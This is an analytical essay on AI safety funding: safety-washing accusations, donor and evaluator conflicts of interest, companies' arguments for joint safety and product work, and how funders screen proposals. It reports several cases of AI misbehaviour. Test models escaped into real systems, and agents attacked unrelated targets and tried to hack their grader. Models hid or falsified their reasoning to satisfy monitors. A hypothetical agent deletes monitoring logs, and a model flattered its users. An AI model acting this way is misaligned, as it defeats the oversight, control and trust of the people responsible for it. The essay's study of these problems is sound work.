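Companies faced much louder accusations of safety-washing in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. The Center for AI Safety, where most of Ren's co-authors worked, signed the statement and said so in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

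Other signatories included Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting to speed AI up. They can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading and still disagree about what a safe company would do. Readers can check the claims about pledges and lobbying against documents, but "not a safe AI company" is a judgement that depends on which company Anthropic is compared with and whether the reader thinks anybody should be building such systems.

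In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety. Its share prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding the danger. The dispute is over whether its conduct fits that warning. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Their accounts describe a strained culture but don't establish that the public image was a pretence.

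A funder considering a joint project with an AI company doesn't have to settle the matter, but should allow for it in W.

### Relabelled proposals

Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may describe capabilities work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers. They give no examples and no estimate of how often this happens. But the incentive is obvious, and relabelling work on a method such as RLHF takes almost no effort.

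Dan Hendrycks, the senior researcher on the benchmark study, had earlier recommended "X-Risk Sheets" as a remedy in a comment on Scholl's post. The sheets are a questionnaire for researchers who claim that their paper reduces existential risk. A critic of such forms thought they would make safety-washing worse, because anyone with enough imagination can find a way that almost any AI paper might help. A questionnaire probably works better on honest confusion than on deception, because confused researchers have to think about the mechanism to fill it in, while cynical ones learn from it which words to use.

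### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Funders have incentives of their own. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values this pledge at $112 billion at the initial share price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees may become large donors once they can sell. By late November Anthropic's value had fallen towards $1 trillion, at which the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

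Much of this money will probably go through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is already the largest funder in AI safety. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and names the OpenAI Foundation as the other main channel for the new wealth.

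Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the next wave of money for independent scrutiny depends on how the stock market values AI companies. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A donor whose money depends on those valuations might, without noticing, prefer alignment work that makes products better to work that could delay a release. Some activists expect the new money to go overwhelmingly to technical research, with hardly any for campaigns for a pause.

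The donors' promises to give most of their shares to charity weaken the conflict of interest by leaving them little to gain personally, but don't remove it. The pledges aren't legally binding, and a donor who wants to do a lot of good with the shares still wants them to be valuable. Donors could largely solve the problem by selling their shares first, though many Anthropic employees can't sell most of theirs until spring 2027. There is also a risk of sudden collapse, as when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022 and its creditors clawed back grants from the charitable fund attached to it. A donor quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argued that gifts of legitimately earned shares wouldn't be clawed back, even if the AI industry collapsed.

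Personal ties can matter as much as shares. A former head of Open Philanthropy is married to Anthropic's president. He has disclosed the marriage publicly, along with her pledge to donate 80% of her shares, and said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning it. His disclosure documents the conflict of interest but doesn't show whether it ever changed a grant.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

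In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint about the organisations that test AI systems. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traced links between members, AI companies and charities connected to effective altruism, and found the same donors and many of the same people among them. For example, the head of Guidelight, which sets safety standards, had worked at OpenAI and at a charity that advises donors on AI.

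Bak-Coleman tests independence with a standard from METR, one of the evaluators, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks people would certainly object if oil companies and their investors had similar ties to the groups inspecting them. He expects some to reply that particular people have sold their shares or changed their minds, but says his point is about the structure and how the public will see it.

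The links are documented, but he doesn't identify any assessment they distorted. Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed, so shared funding evidently hasn't kept him quiet. It could still affect less visible choices, such as which risks an evaluator tests for.

One critic worries that AI money makes watchdogs too gentle, but others suspect the opposite influence. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about the dangers of AI. Both concerns could be right about different groups, but nobody can tell from a funding link alone how the money will influence the recipient.

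Companies also fund public grant programmes. In 2019 Amazon agreed to pay half the cost of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI at the US National Science Foundation. The foundation chose the grants itself, which protects individual decisions, but a company can still influence a field by choosing which topic gets extra money. The foundation's later AI safety programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving general performance.

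### Researchers with something to gain

The clearest documented failures concern disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article on AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies that future regulation might affect. A legislator who read the article without knowing this could easily have given it too much weight.

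Rules on declaring conflicts of interest are weak in much of the field. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in research on language processing, but that the main association doesn't require authors to declare them. It argues that a checkbox on the submission form would help a lot. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that researchers who declare payments and shares differ over whether to mention past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company. An alignment researcher who depends on a company for access to its best model may therefore have nothing to declare under a journal's rules.

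*AI Security Priorities* (2026) is an example of fuller disclosure. Its authors recommend new standards and audits for AI security, and state that several of these recommendations could expand the market for the services of Irregular, a company with ties to the project. They also state that the recommendations on AI agents could do the same for another company, Watertight AI. The recommendations may still be right, but readers now know which ones to check against a source with no financial interest in them.

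Such statements don't cover a job that a researcher hopes to get. A researcher who wants to work at an AI company has a reason to choose the methods it uses and to avoid embarrassing it. People often suspect that this incentive shapes academic alignment research, which would help explain why so many papers concern topics that companies already work on. But those topics also attract researchers who find them interesting or can easily get data. The study of conflicts in language research suggests comparing what the same people publish before and after they join a company. This would show whether their work changed when they joined, but it would miss changes they had made years earlier to improve their chances of being hired.

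## How AI companies justify joint safety and product research

Companies that sell AI systems and also do alignment research deny that the research is only a cover for product work. They argue that the two depend on each other, and that a company which wants powerful AI to be safe has good reason to build and sell it. No company sets out the argument in quite this form, but their statements amount to four premises:

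1. AI systems have to be aligned to be useful.
2. Serious safety research needs frontier models, the most capable that exist.
3. Frontier models cost so much that only a business can pay for them.
4. A safety-minded company in the lead changes what its rivals do.

In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless of what it does, having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving the frontier to others.

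The companies use this argument to justify their own spending. It gives a charity less reason to contribute, because if customers' money pays for safety research, a company hardly needs a grant for alignment work those customers want.

### Anthropic's three kinds of research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's projects into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research makes AI systems "generally better at any sort of task", for instance by making language models more efficient. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make systems more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable, including RLHF, constitutional methods and debate. Alignment science studies whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods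 work, and how far their success will carry over to more capable systems. Interpretability is the main example. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which looks for weaknesses in them.

Most commercially useful alignment work falls under alignment capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged a long-running disagreement about whether RLHF "really" was safety research and answered that it was. One reason it gave was that RLHF had been a stepping stone to its work on constitutional methods and debate. It also expected more honest and correctable models to help with alignment research, and it hoped that if alignment made models more valuable, developers would invest more in safety and in detecting failures.

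How much this work matters depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient and there is very little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures. In the pessimistic scenario, no training method works, and researchers have to supply the evidence for halting development. Better training methods prevent catastrophes mainly in the intermediate scenario, where the danger is real but developers can remove much of it by improving methods like constitutional AI. If a new method would remove 0.3 percentage points of risk in the intermediate scenario and none in the others, a funder who gives that scenario a one-in-three chance should set B at 0.10.

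### Useful systems need alignment

OpenAI includes the first premise in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI presented an earlier revision mainly as a way to let users and developers customise models within clear boundaries.

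Some of the additions to OpenAI's Model Spec would improve any assistant. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. Another addition, which customers would seldom notice, tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag signs of misalignment. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed that section but found the document as a whole similar to the old one and disliked some of the changes. For example, the old list of risks separated misaligned goals from execution errors, while the new list puts both under failures that originate with the model. Funders should care about this distinction, even if customers may not, because a model that makes a mistake needs a different remedy from one that skilfully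 pursues a goal its developers forbade.

InstructGPT is good evidence for the first premise, since raters preferred a small aligned model to an unaligned one more than a hundred times its size. But companies can sell a model that is aligned only in the ways customers notice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had escaped and entered real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). In the worst incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The agents ran on unreleased models, so the failure happened before customers could complain about it.

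Customers can also pressure companies to be less cautious. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated its newest models that September partly because of complaints that they cost too much and refused too readily. Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, and fixing them would improve the product without making it less safe. But a company that hears every day about unnecessary refusals, and almost never about harm it prevented, will tend to adjust its models toward fewer refusals.

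OpenAI says it intends to optimise ChatGPT's responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent on the site. That addresses the conflict directly, but users' benefit is hard to measure. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, the resulting model flattered them.

### Safety research needs frontier models

In *Core views*, Anthropic gave four reasons for working with the largest models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Methods such as debate and constitutional AI work only on large models. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic added that access through a company's public service isn't enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning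 require direct access to the model.

Christiano was disappointed with debate at the scale of GPT-3, which supports the second reason. A group that refused to work with large models would have waited a long time for results.

Google DeepMind makes a related case for working on systems like those it already builds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and effort that go into it. If so, researchers can test safety methods on current systems and learn something about slightly stronger ones. Because it is uncertain how soon powerful AI will arrive, the paper also favours safeguards that developers can easily add to current training. Product teams can often adopt such safeguards, and some will improve the product.

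But much useful safety research doesn't need the largest models. Anthropic planned to study deception by training it into small models, and promised not to do this with models capable of serious harm. Its early interpretability results came from small language models. The UK AI Security Institute studied emergent misalignment in open models, and Anthropic's automated researchers developed their methods on small open models before trying them on larger ones.

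Researchers who can wait also pay much less. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. The lower cost helps researchers study problems that today's models already have, but if the next model has a new and dangerous problem, they can't wait three years to study it.

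Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the alignment risks that matter. He likened it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models an "almost endless gold mine" and wrote that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

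This supports the premise that stronger models teach researchers more. It also makes Anthropic's early access to frontier models look less valuable than suggested in *Core views*, which justified that access on the grounds that the research was vital. A defender could answer that staff learned skills in those years that they can use now. But if current models allow a year or more of valuable research, researchers can do that work before anyone trains a much stronger model. The premise justifies having access to very capable models, but it doesn't show that a safety-minded company has to build the most capable one or keep building the next one as fast as it can.

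Researchers may not even need to work for the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. If such arrangements become common, and the evaluators can run experiments as well as inspect the company's practices, a charity could pay for frontier safety research without subsidising the model.

### Frontier models need revenue

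Charities can't afford to train frontier models. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that when he and his colleagues first measured how models improve with scale, a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, which an academic grant could cover. By 2025 companies were moving towards models that cost $1 billion and even $10 billion. All of Coefficient Giving's grants to date, across every cause, would not pay for one $10 billion model.

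A profitable company can also pay for research that earns nothing. Amodei's example is interpretability, which had no commercial value for about the first four years of Anthropic's work on it. The company kept a team on it throughout and published the results. This is the best evidence that commercial success can pay for protective work, although Anthropic's money at the time came mostly from investors in return for a share of future profits.

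Google DeepMind's parent company has a vast advertising business that could pay for a safety laboratory even if nobody bought its AI models. Despite this other source of income, Google reorganised its research to compete when ChatGPT appeared to threaten the advertising business.

The main objection to the premise is that a company that needs revenue will choose its work according to what brings in revenue. Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT and then led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for crucial research. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike soon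 joined Anthropic, another commercial laboratory, so his complaint was about how OpenAI divided its resources and not about commercial laboratories in general.

Others have since said similar things about the whole industry. An insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, even though researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. The companies partly agree about the pressure. Anthropic wrote in a paper on self-improving AI that, without global coordination, companies will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure (described in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning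 about AI risks*).

A funder can therefore accept that frontier models need revenue and still doubt that the revenue goes to safety. Knowing how much computing power a company's safety researchers get, and who can take it away, would help the funder judge whether it does. Leike's team was promised a specific share of computing power and, by his account, still ran short.

### A careful leader changes what rivals do

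Anthropic could have been first to release a popular chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to *Core views*, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later put the delay at roughly six months. He said the company hadn't been sure the model was safe and hadn't wanted to "kick off a race". He thought the decision had real commercial costs but set the company's culture. Anthropic began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

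The delay is good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, at least when the amount was small. It may also have postponed the race between AI companies by some months, but it is poor evidence of influence over rivals. It did not persuade any of them to wait, and OpenAI started the race by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how one company's responsible practices are supposed to spread to others. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

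Amodei's best public example of Anthropic influencing its rivals is the responsible scaling policy it introduced in September 2023. The policy commits the company to stricter security and safeguards as its models reach more dangerous levels of ability. He said at CFR that other companies published comparable policies within months, though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them too. The essay *Two Anthropics* suggests instead that large laboratories developed similar policies in parallel because they faced similar regulatory pressure. The order of events fits both explanations. Better evidence would be a practice that cost rivals money, that no regulator was asking for, and that they adopted after losing staff to Anthropic over it. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that such cases exist, but he doesn't name one.

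When a careful company refuses to sell what a customer wants, a rival can supply it instead of following the company's example. In February 2026, the US Defense Department reduced its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its terms for military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

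Which company is more cautious can change. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks and introduced new safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. A funder who had backed Anthropic because they expected it always to be the more cautious company would have had to reconsider, although one decision about one model is a small sample.

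Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz's main objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic's lead induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent from second place. If a company can get most of the influence from there, it has much less reason to lead.

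In the formula, the influence belongs in B and the acceleration in K. In Jensen and colleagues' model, helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, which suggests that the comparison is a demanding test.

### Disputes over the founders' record

Some critics reject the whole argument on historical grounds. One long essay on the EA Forum contends that the people who founded Anthropic had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start, by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then founding a competitor. Its author says it isn't a balanced analysis, but one episode in it bears directly on the companies' premises, because people who had helped create a lead for the sake of safety didn't get to decide how it was used. According to Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately,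 which would give researchers time to make it safe. OpenAI made GPT-3 available to developers in June 2020, and Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of that year.

Anthropic's founders could reply that this is why they needed their own company. Amodei says they left OpenAI because they didn't think its leaders took the risks seriously enough. But a new company also has investors and competitors, and the critics think pressure from both has changed Anthropic's behaviour at the frontier.

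Their main example is an assurance that Anthropic may have given. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls coming away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build very strong models for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for others to advance the public frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, reportedly had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier. Some employees have answered that this was never an explicit commitment, only a priority that the company may have followed for a time.

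*Core views* fits the employees' account slightly better, because its promise to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities is much weaker than a promise never to lead. But two well-informed people came away from private conversations with the same stronger impression, which is hard to dismiss, and the company gained from their goodwill. In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has navigated the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes. He argues that its record still vindicates the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead. The lesson for funders is to get an assurance in writing, along with what would count as breaking it.

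The second dispute is over how Anthropic responds to bad news. In *Core views*, it promised to act as though alignment might be practically impossible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, and to sound the alarm if the evidence suggested that alignment was impossible. Critics complained that Anthropic never said what evidence would be enough. They also objected that in July 2025 Amodei said he saw no evidence that people would be unable to control the technology. He has since called for slower progress and laws to limit its speed, which is at least a partial alarm. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

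Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting him set the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, had just made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares. Limiting the pace of AI development could benefit whichever company is ahead. This is a reason to have governments write the rules, which Amodei also wants, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

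### When the strongest models can't go on sale

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several people feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

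OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are among thousands of employees. But they describe a problem that both companies publicly acknowledge.

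The report casts doubt on the claim that commercial success pays for safety. Both companies had enormous revenues, yet the methods for controlling their best models had fallen behind. Revenue also pays for capability, so if a company spends a fixed tenth of its budget on safety, a larger budget doesn't increase safety spending relative to the rest. Poorer companies might have fallen even further behind, but more revenue alone can't be expected to close the gap.

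Every month that a company can't sell a finished model costs it money, so making the model safe enough to release is very valuable. This seems to give the company a strong reason to invest in alignment, but its immediate need is for the model to pass the tests required for release. Mills's sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Training such a model until it passes could make it better at deceiving monitors without making it safer. A funder should expect companies to spend heavily on passing release tests, and should ask who is checking that the tests still measure safety.

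A company can also profit from a model without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for programming, work by AI agents and generating data, but had no plans to sell. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own systems. An internal model can help build the next one, and the company may later earn back the internal model's cost through better products.

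Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Keeping it internal also removes customer complaints, which are the main commercial pressure for alignment. Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through products for business, science or mathematics. Buyers could then judge the results but could not tell whether the model had tried to disable its monitoring while producing them. Only people with access to the company's internal systems could find that out, and they would be independent only if someone other than the company paid them.

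## How funders screen proposals, with four worked cases

Philanthropists now have enough money to fund a lot of independent AI safety work, and they are spending it quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

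The figures for the other funders below are rough estimates from public information. Some money may appear twice, because funders sometimes give to one another.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | About $250 million |
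| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | About $30 million | About $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money | About $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | About $10 million | About $20 million |

AI companies also pay into a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set up in 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers, along with several charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

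Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact, so its grantmakers need rules that they can apply quickly, though a bad rule is expensive when grants are this large.

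### Rules about where the safety gain comes from

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to screen out product work in a $20 million programme it ran with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by raising its scores on standard performance measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Applicants also had to say in plain English what they meant by safety, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to test it. NSF returned proposals for more than $800,000 without review unless the plan included an experiment on a real system.

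One reader pointed out that this rule is much narrower than a ban on capability spillovers. It excludes work that makes a system safer only by making it more competent. A project could still qualify if it improved a model's awareness of its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, or if it produced tools with more uses in capabilities research than in safety.

InstructGPT shows how much the choice of metric matters. RLHF made the model worse on some standard benchmarks, but raters much preferred it to GPT-3. In early 2022, an applicant proposing the same work could have argued that it wouldn't improve standard metrics. That would be harder to argue today, because users' votes have become a standard way to rank chatbots.

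Open Philanthropy looked instead at the kind of failure a project studies. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) explained that sufficiently capable systems might defeat RLHF by exploiting the reward or deceiving their human supervisors. For work on inputs that make models misbehave, its *TAIS RFP* (2025) therefore asked for competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues something its developers tried to prevent. Open Philanthropy did not want cases where the model merely hallucinates, misunderstands or gets derailed, because it expected such mistakes to go away as models became more capable.

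An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder because it confused two names has made a mistake. But if it deletes the monitoring logs, and finds another way to do so when the researchers move them, it is competently pursuing a goal. Open Philanthropy admits that there is no clear line between the two, but looks for actions that serve a goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation.

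This criterion is partly about additionality, since a grant to remove a failure achieves little if ordinary progress will remove it anyway. But a failure can persist without looking like the pursuit of a goal, and a rare mistake can still do enormous damage if people give more capable systems more responsibility. The criterion is therefore more useful for identifying promising projects than for ruling out the rest.

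### Rules about spillovers and additionality

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika devised the most detailed of these screens, the "X-risk sheet", in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Researchers use it to explain how their project would reduce existential risk, which hazards or failures it addresses, and whether the results depend on strong assumptions or reliable human supervision. In a separate part on the balance between safety and capabilities, they have to describe a way their work could speed up progress in general capabilities, and say whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals. The list includes reasoning, planning and efficiency, as well as helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so RLHF for a chatbot would raise a concern immediately.

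Commercial usefulness also counts in a project's favour on the same worksheet. Researchers have to say whether their approach strongly trades off against general capabilities or economic value, because competition might stop companies from using an approach that does. A method that is popular with customers does well on this question and badly on the one about helpfulness. The worksheet has no formula for combining the answers, so the reviewer has to decide which matters more.

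In 2023, a prospective donor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, said they would have given it $300,000–400,000 if they hadn't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. One of the fund's managers replied that most capability advances from people in the AI safety community had come from work that aimed directly at capabilities, such as GPT-3. The manager guessed that research advances its intended target about ten times as effectively as anything it affects incidentally.

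On this guess, a year of safety research might produce ten units of safety progress and one of capability progress. Under the formula, if developers use up 40% of the safety gain by taking more risk, six units remain. The year's work then reduces risk overall as long as a unit of capability progress adds less than six times the risk that a unit of safety progress removes. The manager also thought that people overestimate how much one or two researchers can add to a capabilities field that already employs so many.

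But the manager made an exception for people who had started doing applied RLHF, and thought that those who had used it to make language models commercially viable "did not do a good thing". The tenfold discount makes little sense for such work, because the work targets the property that makes a model useful to customers. Another manager said RLHF was probably the strongest example of technical safety work that might be harmful overall, and had milder worries about constitutional methods. This manager rarely evaluated alignment grants, though, and admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well.

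A funder can sometimes reduce spillovers by specifying more precisely what it wants measured. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* warns applicants that many abilities are dual-use. For example, an agent that is good at working out what others want can help them or exploit them. The foundation is particularly likely to fund definitions and measurements that distinguish desirable abilities, or desirable uses of an ability, from undesirable ones.

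AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers researchers £50,000 to £200,000, has a written rule on additionality. AISI's *Grants* says proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The rule is clear, but it covers only whether the research happens, not how much of its effect depends on the grant.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited full proposals from 101 and funded 60. AISI lists five criteria for the initial screening: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None directly concerns spillovers or additionality, although reviewers may have considered both later. One funded project studies a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network during training. Its researchers hope to make training more predictable and steer it towards aligned models, but they will also test whether a related change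 makes training faster and improves performance. The X-risk sheet would draw attention to any efficiency gains, while a reviewer using AISI's criteria could count them as evidence that developers will adopt the method.

### How reliably people can judge proposals

All these rules require someone to judge research that hasn't happened yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) measured how well people and AI models do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each researcher scored proposals from 1 to 5 using a written rubric, discussed them with a partner and revised the scores.

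Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more often than if they had tossed coins. Suppose that one proposal really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 53% then corresponds to a q of about 62%. A majority vote of five such researchers would be right about 72% of the time. That is probably optimistic, since researchers from the same small field share some mistakes, which a vote can't cancel out.

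Even after discussion, the agreement rate across all comparisons was only 49%. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, but these accounted for just 65 of 353 comparisons. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77%. A stricter calculation, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%. So experienced people can often agree about clear cases. For the rest, a funder should ask reviewers how sure they are and give little weight to the reviews of those who are unsure.

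These figures may understate how well careful grantmaking works. One reader of the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal. Coefficient Giving can investigate a grant for far longer, even if it decides in 12 days. But the researchers only had to say which proposal was better, not estimate how much a method would speed up AI or what companies would do without it.

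Using recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A funder can reduce both by giving reviewers more time and checking the literature for them. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

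A critic who ran grant competitions for homelessness services for five years, then built up an AI advocacy group, complained of never learning what the group's donors expected. The critic has argued that funders of AI governance work should publish scoring rules and explain in writing whenever they depart from them. The researchers in the TASTE study had a rubric and still disagreed, so written rules won't make judgements reliable on their own. But a funder can decide in advance how much novelty should count, which would remove some of the disagreement over weights, though not the uncertainty about K.

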